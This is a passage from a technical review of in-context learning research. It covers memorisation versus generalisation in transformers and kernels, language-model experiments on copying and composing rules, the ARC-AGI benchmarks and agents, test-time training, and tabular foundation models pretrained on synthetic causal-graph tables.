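A preference for simple solutions could come from the architecture, the optimiser, the objective or the data, and most of these studies change only one or two of them. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) provides the best evidence against a special role for attention. It uses kernel regression, which predicts the answer to a new input from the answers to similar training inputs. The measure of similarity is fixed in advance, so the method has no attention and learns no internal features. Each input was a whole regression prompt, written as one long vector.

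As the number of training prompts grew, the kernel method first predicted with the average of the training tasks, then learned roughly the formula that linear attention uses, and finally added corrections that pulled its estimate of the task towards the nearest training task. The kernels studied learn low-degree polynomials first. The general linear attention formula has degree three, because it multiplies an output, an input and the query, while memorising requires higher degrees. On this account, a model that generalises has so far underfitted its training data.

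The degree-three formula depends only on the average and covariance of the training tasks, while the memorising corrections depend on finer statistics, such as how heavy the tails are. A large random sample from a normal distribution leaves little to memorise because its finer statistics are close to those of the distribution itself. The account predicts that even a small pool of tasks should leave little to memorise if it is chosen to have the same property. Turnbull and Simon picked four tasks in three dimensions with an average of zero and equal variance in every direction. A network with fixed features learned to solve new tasks almost perfectly and hadn't begun to memorise after a billion training prompts.

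They then trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 tasks in eight dimensions, far fewer than the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. The pools differed mainly in kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. All the transformers first approached ridge regression. With an ordinary random pool, they soon began to memorise. Reducing the excess kurtosis to 30% of its usual value delayed memorisation, and with no excess kurtosis the transformer kept generalising until training ended. Every pool had the same number of tasks, so that number alone doesn't fully measure coverage. The theory covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs.

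Other architectures also generalise before they memorise. The best GRU that Lee and colleagues trained on Omniglot lost most of its in-context ability later in training. Outside in-context learning, *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar sequence in networks that classify coloured digits. With little data, the networks relied on colour, a simple but unreliable clue. More data led them to use the digit's shape, and still more could lead them to memorise watermarks that predicted the label only in the training environments.

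Architecture still affects the timing. Wurgaft and colleagues found that widening the perceptron layers in their transformers increased memorising and lowered the fitted complexity penalty. The optimiser's settings, such as the penalty on large weights, also matter.

The trade-off might also explain why the models that Goddard and colleagues trained on wide caps of the sphere succeeded outside them, although no one measured the models' complexity. A rule that treats all directions alike is presumably simpler than one specialised for the cap. If this is the reason, the models should eventually stop succeeding outside the cap, because specialising still lowers their loss slightly. A much longer training run could test this.

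## Large language models on unfamiliar tasks

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers wrote the training data and knew which tasks were missing from it. Outside researchers usually can't know this about a commercial language model, because developers rarely publish the training corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025), by contrast, describes a family of open models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, all of which the developers released. Researchers can search such a corpus for a sentence, but searching it for a task is much harder, because thousands of pages may contain examples of the same rule in different words.

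Another difficulty is that a model may learn a rule from the examples in a prompt or only use them to identify a rule it has already learned. Lampinen and colleagues cite experiments in which models still did a task accurately when the examples had random answers, from which they couldn't have learned the rule. In other experiments, listing problems without any solutions raised accuracy. The models had probably identified a kind of task they had learned in training.

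### Patterns of random words

One way around both difficulties is to build prompts from material that can't have occurred in training. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, did this with randomly chosen tokens. They tested Pythia, a set of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and several Llama models on four such tasks:

- *Copying*: The prompt contains a random sequence, a target word, some random filler and then the same sequence again. The right continuation is the target word.
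- *Copying with gaps*: Random words interrupt the sequence, and they differ between its two appearances.
- *Word position*: Each example lists a few random words and then repeats the one in a certain position, such as the second.
- *Word content*: Each example is a list of random words with a label that depends on which marker word the list contains.

Two more tasks drew on stored knowledge. In one, the model translated single words, and in the other, it had to answer as if two countries had swapped capitals.

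The table gives the accuracy of two of the models on the random-token tasks.

| Task | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, ten-token sequence | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| The same with a ten-token gap | 70.7% | 93.7% |
| First of four words | 77.8% | 87.8% |
| Second of four words | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| Third of four words | 29.7% | 33.8% |
| Last of four words | 90.1% | 99.1% |
| Two marker words, no other words | 99.4% | 100.0% |
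| Two marker words, ten other words | 66.9% | 71.8% |

The near-perfect copying rules out pure memorisation, because the training text can't have contained these sequences. But for the second and third words, Pythia is about as accurate as picking one of the four at random. A transformer should easily be able to represent this rule, since the right word is always the same distance from the end of the list. Ordinary text probably gives a model little practice at inferring such a distance from examples.

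Niu and colleagues also found that models copied rarer tokens less accurately. They couldn't count tokens across the whole corpus, so to estimate rarity they used each token's number in the model's vocabulary, where common tokens usually come first. The correlation between this number and accuracy was −0.76 for Pythia 12B, and it was also negative for every other Pythia model. During training, the models learned to copy common tokens first, and the gap in accuracy later narrowed but didn't close.

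They conclude that in-context learning is neither memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm, a procedure that works the same way whatever symbols it receives. The claim that it isn't memorisation is well supported, but the other claim depends on what counts as the procedure. Attention finds a match by comparing vectors, and a model has had less training on the vectors of rare tokens. Even a fully general lookup circuit would make more mistakes if those vectors were poor. Frequency may not be the only cause, since the tokens they drew from the vocabulary could also be fragments of words, and the models did best on a control set of common whole words.

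Copying also accounts for much of the apparent skill of language models in unfamiliar contexts. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) examined a group of predictions that a seven-billion-parameter model made accurately even though similar contexts had been rare in its training. In 61% of these cases, the previous token had appeared earlier in the same text, followed by the same next token, compared with 11% in the rest of the corpus.

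### Accuracy and frequency in the corpus

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues introduced the idea of checking a model's accuracy against word counts in its corpus. They tested three open models on arithmetic and time-unit conversions. The models' corpus, the Pile, was public, so they could count how often each number occurred in it.

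GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, answered 36% of multiplication questions correctly with two examples in the prompt. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the tenth of the numbers that appeared most often in its pretraining data than on the tenth that appeared least often. Even the rarer numbers appeared there millions of times.

These are correlations, and frequent numbers may also be easier. Round numbers such as 10 and 20 are both common and simple to multiply by. But ease can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-J was over 20 points more accurate with 24 than with 23.

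Another of their tests gives better evidence about learning from the prompt. They replaced the word "plus" with the symbol #, so the model had to work out from the examples that # meant addition. With 16 examples, GPT-J answered 26% of these questions correctly, compared with 89% when the question used the word "plus". It could do the sums but usually failed to infer which operation to use. Going from 2 to 16 examples raised its accuracy from 8% to 26%, but the accuracy gap between frequent and infrequent numbers grew from 18 to 39 points, so the extra examples helped mainly with frequent numbers.

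The gap nearly disappeared when GPT-J converted decades into years, which only requires adding a zero to the end of the number. With eight examples, the model was almost perfect. Accuracy seems to depend much less on how often the model has seen a particular number when the rule works directly on the text.

GPT-J is far weaker than current models, but more recent work also finds that frequency in the training data matters. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) trained models with 3.4 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens from different collections of web text, then tested them on school science questions without examples. The model scored 74% after training on the collection where the questions' vocabulary was most common, and 61% after training on the one where it was least common. Both collections contained at least 99.98% of the vocabulary, so almost no words were new to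 either model. The collection that led to the higher score, FineWeb-Edu, consists of text selected for its educational value, so the model trained on it probably also learned more science.

### Copying an example or combining two rules

A prompt with invented words can also show how a model arrives at its answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave language models small made-up grammars, with new words and endings in every prompt. In one prompt, the ending -il means "small", -or means "big", -um means "one" and -nak means "many". The model sees examples of three of the four combinations of size and number, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and has to translate "big many wug". Combining the definitions gives wug-or-nak, while copying the endings of the closest example gives wug-or-um.

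Of 17 models, six clearly favored the copied answer, eight favored the combined one, and three fell in between. Size didn't explain the split. Pythia 12B favored the copied answer, while Qwen3 1.7B, about a seventh of its size, favored the combined one. Most of the models were transformers, so the difference probably came largely from their training.

To see when the ability develops, Yang and colleagues tested saved versions of OLMo-2 7B from different points in pretraining. At first, the model's answer depended mostly on the closest example. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the word "many" in the question began to influence it more. The model chose among the four combinations better than chance only after about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could write the right form unaided after about 3.6 trillion. It learned to combine two endings in a new way hundreds of billions of tokens after it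 had learned to copy the word, look up each ending and reproduce the combinations in the prompt.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that models in the same family learned skills in a similar order, starting with copying a label that appeared twice in the prompt. Choosing a label by the class of the item came last, and OLMo-2 1B never learned it, even after four trillion tokens. The 7B model had learned it by 630 billion tokens. Model size did matter here, since both models came from the same developer and trained on similar amounts of text.

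Copying isn't always a mistake, because a prompt may support more than one rule. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models on prompts in which the example answers were all the same or counted up 1, 2, 3, but the right answer to the query broke the pattern. If the examples ask for the number of letters in a word and every word has five, "count the letters" and "always answer 5" fit equally well. OLMo-3 7B followed the surface pattern, and its accuracy on letter counting stayed near zero throughout pretraining. OLMo-3 32B did the intended task more often, though it sometimes suddenly stopped as training continued. The smaller model's failure is one of inductive bias in the original sense, because the examples didn't rule out its answer.

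### What extra training transfers

To find out what the copying models lacked, Yang and colleagues continued pretraining SmolLM2, an open 1.7-billion-parameter model that favored copying. They replaced 3% of the text with synthetic documents that define endings and then use them. These documents didn't contain the test words or endings. After 50 million tokens, the model had almost stopped favoring the copied answer, and by the end of training it wrote the right form nearly every time.

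Other changes failed. Training on a billion tokens of real text that defined terms and later used them made no difference. In a smaller model, a penalty that stopped certain attention heads from attending to the closest example didn't produce the right answer. The model needed repeated training on answering questions from definitions in the prompt.

The practice didn't have to include the missing combination. For the smaller model, documents that already showed every combination asked for, attached to another word, worked just as well. A little practice extended to cases that the training didn't cover, as it did for the transformers that learned new sums of waves after training on one kind of sum.

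Yang and colleagues trained five models with seven or eight billion parameters on the same documents. All came close to a perfect score on invented endings but showed no general improvement on other tests of combining rules. A different exercise, in which SmolLM2 had to apply definitions rewritten from real documents, raised its accuracy on classification with made-up labels by up to 17.6 points but did not change its performance on invented endings. These results support the coverage explanation if coverage includes the ways a model is trained to use its prompt as well as the subjects in its training data.

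### A language from a grammar book

Real languages that barely appear on the web provide a more natural test. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested models on Kalamang, a language spoken by fewer than 200 people in Indonesia. The models were given a linguist's grammar, a word list and a set of translated sentences. On chrF, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, the best model scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

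In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the book's translated example sentences from its explanations and found that almost all of the benefit for translation came from the sentences. They therefore disputed the earlier impression that models had learned a language by reading its rules. Grammatical information was more useful for other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical.

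Their result concerns what the models used from the book rather than everything it contained. A model can match words and reuse phrases from a translated sentence, which is close to the copying it learns early in pretraining. To turn an explanation of verb endings into a correct sentence, it must combine several definitions, as in the wug test. The models in both studies are now old, and a model that can reason at length before translating might make better use of the explanations.

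### Puzzles and games made for the test

The computer scientist François Chollet created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which use puzzles written for the test, some of them kept secret, to try to ensure that the tasks are new to the solver. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. This is in-context learning from input-output pairs in almost its original form.

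Scores on the ARC Prize tests have risen quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles. Late that year, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, listed 37.6% for the best commercial model and 54% for a system that repeatedly refined a model's answers. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2026 competition reached 91.25%.

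ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple video games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, rules and goal by acting. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% in the spring of 2026. The table gives later scores under two setups. In the standard one, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses the developer's own adapter, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

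| Model | Standard setup | Developer's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the others come from Faisal. GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Claims that large models can't learn a new game's rules from experience within a prompt are therefore out of date.

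It is harder to say how new the games were. ARC Prize points out that a model can't have memorised the secret ones, but it also published other games of the same kind, and developers could have trained on those or on imitations of them. The games also rely on basic ideas that any large corpus covers, such as objects and space. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues argued that the reasoning of leading models was still limited by the models' knowledge, and warned that this allowed new forms of contamination. In the terms used here, each secret game is an unseen task and may come from an unseen region, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the whole family of games was absent from training.

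The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the result impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) argues that the key question is how robust the ability is. He expects such models to do best where they can verify their answers and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

### The same weights with a better memory

Comparing the two setups gives clearer evidence than the scores alone. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 98.6% with the adapter. Both setups used the same weights, and therefore had the same pretraining coverage. The difference came from how much of its earlier work the model could still use.

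GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed the same effect in a game that OpenAI describes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). No leading model got past the first level under the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its context.

A model can fail at an unfamiliar task because it lost the evidence, even if it could have learned the rule. Neither the range of pretraining tasks nor the model's architecture fully explains this failure. It resembles the memory limit of a recurrent network, but it comes from the software around the model.

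### Reasoning and tools

These agents can write down a guess about the rule, check it against the evidence and try another, whereas the small transformers in the regression experiments had to answer directly after reading the examples. The agents' weights stay the same, so this is still in-context learning in the broad sense, but success does not show that the network can infer the rule in a single pass.

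According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of them. Its score in the standard setup also rose with more reasoning, from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort.

Other systems write their guesses as programs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several agents that score 99% or more on the published demonstration games. One builds a runnable model of the game in Python, tests it and uses it to plan. Another must show that its proposed rules reproduce everything recorded so far before it can move again.

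This kind of check overcomes a weakness of the memorising predictor, which chose y = 2x for a prompt from y = 4x because it compared its candidates only with one another. An agent that runs y = 2x on the examples can find that the function fails on all of them and propose another. Coverage still limits what the agent is likely to propose, but it can build its proposals from everything in a programming language.

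Running code would also help with the sums of a line and a cosine that a small transformer failed on. A model would only have to add the two formulas and use a standard fitting routine to find the numbers, so it would solve the task without needing the ability that the experiment tested.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs a compressed version of an openly available Qwen model with 176 billion parameters, without internet access. In each game, agents test their hypotheses with short series of actions and save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, which they can reread when the context fills up. The agents don't train any weights on the test games. The best entries scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard and 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2's. One entry in each competition used weights that had already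 undergone reinforcement learning, so the model in those entries had practised this way of working beforehand.

### New ciphers and familiar methods

A problem can be new to a model in one respect and familiar in another, as with an unsolved historical cipher. If nobody has solved the cipher, its solution is very unlikely to be in the training corpus, so a model can't recall the key. Random guessing won't find it either, because even a simple cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys.

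Codebreaking methods are well documented. Books and websites explain how to count symbols, guess common words and look for repeated groups, and many include worked solutions. The message is usually in a familiar language too, so a solver can spot a wrong key because it almost always produces nonsense. About 30 letters of a simple substitution cipher in English are usually enough to leave only one readable solution. Historical ciphers often have separate symbols for syllables and names, so they need more text.

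Each unsolved cipher is a new task from a family that the training data covers well. Solving one would show that a model can combine known techniques and apply them to new material. That is valuable, and much research consists of such work. But it would be weaker evidence that a model can learn a family of rules when its training provided neither methods nor a way to check the answer.

### Prompting or changing the weights

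If a model doesn't learn a task from examples in its prompt, it can be fine-tuned on them instead. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on the same data in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. Each example was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 with one of two meaningless labels, "Baz" or "Rud". When the pairs were plotted as points, a straight line separated the two labels, and the researchers varied the line's angle. They gave Llama 3 8B up to 200 examples per label, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data.

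Both methods reached similar accuracy on new pairs at a similar speed. A single angle defines this rule, unlike the random word mappings on which the same model had scored close to chance.

The model made different mistakes when it learned from the prompt than when it was fine-tuned. When it learned from the prompt, it tended to give a pair the same label as an example that shared one of its numbers. It also tilted its boundary towards the diagonal, as if the task were to pick the larger number. Fine-tuning produced a weaker tilt. Confavreux and colleagues attribute these tendencies to pretraining, in which comparing two numbers is presumably a common task. Similar biases appeared in Qwen and Gemma models.

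The order of the examples could also override the rule. When "Baz" and "Rud" strictly alternated, the prompted model gave every query the next label in the sequence, whatever the numbers were. Shuffling the examples removed the problem, and longer repeating patterns had little or no effect. A user with an unfamiliar task should therefore shuffle the examples, since a model may otherwise follow a familiar but unintended pattern in their order.

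In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) taught models made-up facts and tested them on consequences such as reversals. For example, a model that learns that one invented creature is larger than another should also know that the second is smaller than the first. Models generally drew such conclusions more flexibly when the facts were in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them. The gap narrowed when the researchers had a model spell out the consequences and added them to the fine-tuning data. Confavreux and colleagues note that other studies have found tasks on which fine-tuning generalises better.

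Changing the weights helps most when the model lacks the procedure that the task requires. For example, SmolLM2's prompts already contained everything needed to form the right word, but the model learned to combine the definitions only through further training. Pretraining can reduce the number of examples such training requires. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), a study of whether small models can discover the concept of zero, models did poorly until their training data included a few relevant examples. With 64 such examples, 0.64% of the data, a model pretrained on ordinary text scored above 60%. A model without that pretraining consistently needed more examples.

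Test-time training combines the two approaches by updating the model's weights on the examples in a single prompt, answering the query and then discarding the update. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) applied it to the original ARC puzzles in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. They treated each example in turn as the query and the rest as the prompt, and created more training data by rotating and flipping the grids. A model with eight billion parameters solved 53% of the public validation puzzles, up to six times as many as fine-tuned models without this step. Test-time training also raised accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8% on a set of difficult language tasks with ten examples each.

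Some of this gain comes from what the researchers knew about the puzzles. Rotating a grid produces a valid new example only if the rule still makes sense after the rotation, so the procedure adds an inductive bias that suits ARC. For an unfamiliar task without such symmetries, the model has only a handful of examples to train on. The method also takes more computation than prompting, since it needs a separate training run for each task. Frieder's agents show that on later versions of the benchmark, a stronger model can do without this training by testing programs on the examples.

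## Models trained on deliberately broad synthetic tasks

If the pretraining mixture determines what a model can learn in context, a model trained only on a wide range of artificial tasks should work on real problems. This approach has worked best on tables of data, where the usual problem is to predict one column, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, from the others. For about 20 years the best methods for this were gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and need separate training for every table.

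In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe TabPFN, a transformer that reads a whole table as its prompt. The rows with known answers serve as examples, and the model predicts the missing answers in all the other rows in one pass, without changing its weights.

### Making the training tables

A program makes each training table by first choosing the table's size and difficulty at random. It then generates a random causal graph, a set of points joined by arrows that run from causes to effects. For every row, the program feeds random numbers into the graph's starting points and passes them along the arrows. Each arrow applies a function, such as a small random neural network, a random decision tree or a rule that turns numbers into categories, and adds noise. The program picks some points as the table's input columns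 and another as the column to predict. Finally, it may distort or round the values and delete some of them.

In a small graph, the first point might hold a random number a. One arrow from it might lead to b = sin(2a) plus noise, and another to a category c, which is "high" if a is above 0.3 and "low" otherwise. If the program picks b as the input column and c as the target, the model has to predict c from b, although neither causes the other. The next table comes from a different graph with different functions.

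Hollmann and colleagues trained the transformer on about 130 million such tables, which took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards. They hid the answers in some rows of each table and penalised the model for giving the true answers a low probability. As in the regression test bed, no model can achieve a lower average loss than the Bayesian predictor whose prior is the task distribution. Researchers in this field therefore call the table generator "the prior".

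The architecture also suits tables. Each cell has its own representation, and attention alternates between cells in the same row and cells in the same column. Because the same weights apply to every row and column, the model can process tables larger than any it was trained on.

### Results on real tables

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real data sets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. For each data set, they scored the best method 1 and the worst 0. The table compares TabPFN's average scores with those of CatBoost, the strongest tree-based method with default settings.

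| Problem | TabPFN, default | CatBoost, default | TabPFN, tuned | CatBoost, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting categories | 0.939 | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Predicting numbers | 0.923 | 0.872 | 0.968 | 0.875 |

Tuning took up to four hours per data set, while the default TabPFN needed an average of 2.8 seconds to predict categories. The scores are relative, so a gap of 0.187 doesn't mean that TabPFN was right 19 percentage points more often. Given half the rows, TabPFN did as well as the next best method did with all of them.

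The training tables had at most 2,048 example rows and 160 columns, and some of the test tables were several times larger. The model's success on these larger tables therefore comes partly from its architecture.

These results are strong evidence that training on deliberately broad synthetic tasks transfers to real data, because the training set contained no real tables from which the model could have memorised answers. In *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions*, Huang (2026) relied on this advantage to test predictions of company earnings. A language model's training data may include a company's results for the following year, but the synthetic tables used to pretrain Google's TabFM can't. TabFM predicted changes in earnings more accurately than a fine-tuned language model and several tree-based methods.

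The results are much weaker evidence that a model can learn tasks outside its mixture. A generator that combines random graphs, neural networks, trees and noise can imitate many relationships, so a real loan table may be an unseen task without coming from an unseen region or family. There is no simple way to calculate how probable a given real table is under such a generator. Hollmann and colleagues also tuned the generator to real data, using random search to choose the settings that worked best on a separate collection of real tables.

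### Newer models

Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, raised the supported data set size to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns in *TabPFN-2.5* (2025). *TabPFN-3* raised the number of rows to a million, still with only synthetic pretraining data. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the September 2026 version has 220 million parameters and ranks first on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets. It leads AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many kinds of model, by 130 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about two out of three comparisons. It also takes a fifth of the time.

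Competition on TabArena is close. In November, *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) reported that Amazon's model of the same name led all single models on the benchmark after Amazon widened its mix of synthetic data.

*TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical data sets. The pretrained tabular models were the strongest group overall, but tree-based models and tuned perceptrons were competitive and often did best when time or computation was limited.

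### Changing only the prior or only the architecture

Successive versions of TabPFN changed both the prior and the architecture, so their progress doesn't show which change mattered. In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) changed only the prior (the table generator) and kept the architecture, optimiser and amount of computation fixed. They argue that the usual generators make tables that are too tidy, with smooth distributions, no missing values, and examples and queries from the same population.

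Their own generator can combine several kinds of causal mechanism in one table. It also deletes values depending on the value itself or on another column. In some tables, it adds a column that predicts the answer well in the examples, but in the queries the relationship is weak or reversed. This can happen in real data too, as when a ward number predicts an illness in one hospital but not in another.

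Models trained on these tables were more accurate on real benchmarks, and the gains were largest on irregular data. Bouadi and colleagues found that the variety of mechanisms, the realistic flaws, and the differences between examples and queries each helped independently. The improvement came where the designers had filled gaps in the prior, as the coverage explanation predicts.

*TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that the new model did substantially worse when trained on the prior of its predecessor, TabICL. The researchers used general principles to make the new prior varied, mostly without experimental feedback, because testing each detail would have been impractical and might have fitted the prior to the validation data. It is therefore less likely that the new prior worked only because they had tailored it to the benchmarks.

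Architecture also mattered in this model. In softmax attention, every extra row takes some weight away from the relevant rows. If one relevant row scores 5 points higher than all the others, it gets about 60% of the weight when there are 100 other rows, but only 1% when there are 15,000. Qu and colleagues counter this "attention fading" by multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the size of the table and also depends on the query.

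One test of the new attention scaling used a single example to show the right label for a small cluster of points, then added more and more examples from other clusters. The model with the new scaling stayed at 100% accuracy with 15,000 irrelevant examples, while an otherwise similar model with ordinary attention could no longer find the cluster. A model can therefore fail on a large table because of its attention mechanism, even if its prior covers the relationship in the table.

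The opposite experiment applies the same prior to different architectures. *Mitra* (2025) mixes causal models with generators based on decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting. It selects generators by how well a model trained on each one alone performs on real tables, how varied the generator's tables are, and how much they differ from other generators' tables. According to the *Mitra-v2 Technical Report* (2026), the mixture was better than a single prior, and it worked both for models that represent whole rows and for models that represent individual cells. Both designs use attention, however, so the result provides little evidence about recurrent networks or perceptrons.

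The same report describes a much broader prior for Mitra-v2, which kept the first version's small network. Mitra-v2's performance is statistically indistinguishable from that of TabFM, which has 1.6 billion parameters, about 21 times as many. The two models also differ in other ways, but the result at least shows that a broad prior can greatly help a small model.

### Do the failures match gaps in the prior?

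TabPFN was originally pretrained on synthetic tasks with at most ten categories to predict, and it could not handle more without help. TabICLv2 was also pretrained on at most ten, but it handles problems with more categories by splitting them into several problems with ten or fewer each.

By 2026, benchmarks had revealed more weaknesses. Prior Labs cites a study by Purucker and colleagues in which the best tabular models fell behind tuned conventional methods on very large or wide tables and on columns with text or very many categories. They also fell behind when the queries came from a later period than the examples or from a group missing from them, such as a new hospital.

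For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs changed the prior to include more tables with many columns, many categories, or queries from a new group. The model improved on its predecessor in every part of the benchmark. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, it matched the best conventional methods at predicting for new groups and later periods. When the benchmark included larger tables, ensembles of tuned perceptrons still did best on these problems.

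It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the prior, because TabPFN-3.5 is also twice as wide as its predecessor and encodes each cell differently, partly to tell many categories apart. For some tables with grouped rows, Prior Labs also let the model see each row's group, which departs slightly from the benchmark's usual procedure.

Other failures don't match an obvious gap in the training tasks. Hollmann and colleagues expected tree-based methods to do better than TabPFN on regression problems with very abrupt changes, even though TabPFN's training prior included decision trees and step functions. Such functions may be harder for a neural network to fit even when its training covers them.

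Tabular models can have trouble with inputs beyond the range of the examples, as the small transformers did in function fitting. Prior Labs offers a separate version of TabPFN-3 for extrapolation, which processes the inputs differently before they reach the network.

Real data can still improve these models. TabPFN-2.5 became more accurate after further training on real tables, so the synthetic prior evidently lacked or underweighted some patterns that real tables share.

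### Scrambled images and the size of memory

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, tried to train a general learner with as little built-in structure as possible. They made the tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the images by multiplying the pixels by a different random matrix, and shuffled the ten labels.

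With few training tasks, the transformer memorised them and gained nothing from the examples in its prompt. With more, it used the examples to recognise which training task it faced, but it still failed on new tasks. It learned new tasks from the prompt only when it was trained on at least 8,192 tasks and its network was large enough.

The resulting learner also worked on other image collections. The table shows accuracy after 99 examples; guessing would give about 10%. Gradient descent here means training an ordinary network on the same examples.

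| Method | Digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Japanese characters (KMNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 19.4% |
| LSTM | 25.4% | 28.1% | 18.1% | 12.1% |
| Gradient descent | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 14.8% |
| VSML | 79.0% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 24.1% |

The transformer trained on digits did as well on clothing as one trained on clothing. This transfer is impressive, but simply comparing the query with each labelled example would also work on all four collections. Clothing may therefore be a new kind of input for the model without requiring a new way of learning.

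VSML is an earlier method with built-in symmetries that make the order of the inputs and labels irrelevant. Such structure greatly reduces the number of training tasks a learner needs. The transformer doesn't have these symmetries, but it came close to VSML's performance by training on many more tasks, so broad training can to some extent replace a suitable inductive bias.

Kirsch and colleagues traced much of the LSTM's disadvantage to memory. Its poor results look like strong evidence for the architecture explanation, because it had trained on the same kind of tasks. But when they trained several architectures with states of different sizes, those with equally large states learned about equally well, even when their parameter counts differed widely. This fits the proofs that a fixed-size state limits what a model can retrieve from its prompt.

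The in-context learner, trained only on digits, still had difficulty with photographs. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to about 45% when the researchers passed the images through a network trained on ordinary photographs before giving them to the learner. The learned procedure could be reused, but it needed features suited to photographs.

A wide mixture of tasks can also slow training, as the analysis of heavy-tailed mixtures suggested. The loss in these experiments often stayed flat for tens of thousands of steps. Adding tasks lengthened this plateau, and larger batches shortened it. Using one fixed arrangement of the labels in part of each batch removed the plateau, because the model could memorise this easier problem first and then learn to use the prompt.

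### Training on random programs

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea of broad coverage to its limit. It starts from Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data. A program of L bits has prior weight 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. Every computable pattern has some weight, so the prior has no gaps of the kind that make the memorising predictor fail.

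No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, so Grau-Moya and colleagues approximated it. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps and trained networks to predict the output. They compared transformers with four kinds of recurrent network, two of which had extra memory.

Larger networks predicted better in every architecture. Transformers transferred best to 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, but their accuracy rose only slightly. LSTMs transferred best to a family of random sequences in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. Among networks trained directly on the test family, transformers failed on sequences four times as long as those in training, while LSTMs performed best. Even with very broad training data, the architecture affected which tasks benefited.

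The gains are small partly because random programs rarely resemble the tasks people care about. A random program could print a novel or play chess, but the chance of sampling one that does is negligible.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show how much this can matter. The ideal predictor's total squared error on a task grows at most in proportion to K, the length in bits of the shortest program for the task. For a trained model whose loss exceeds the ideal by η bits, the worst-case error is of the order

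K + η × 2^K.

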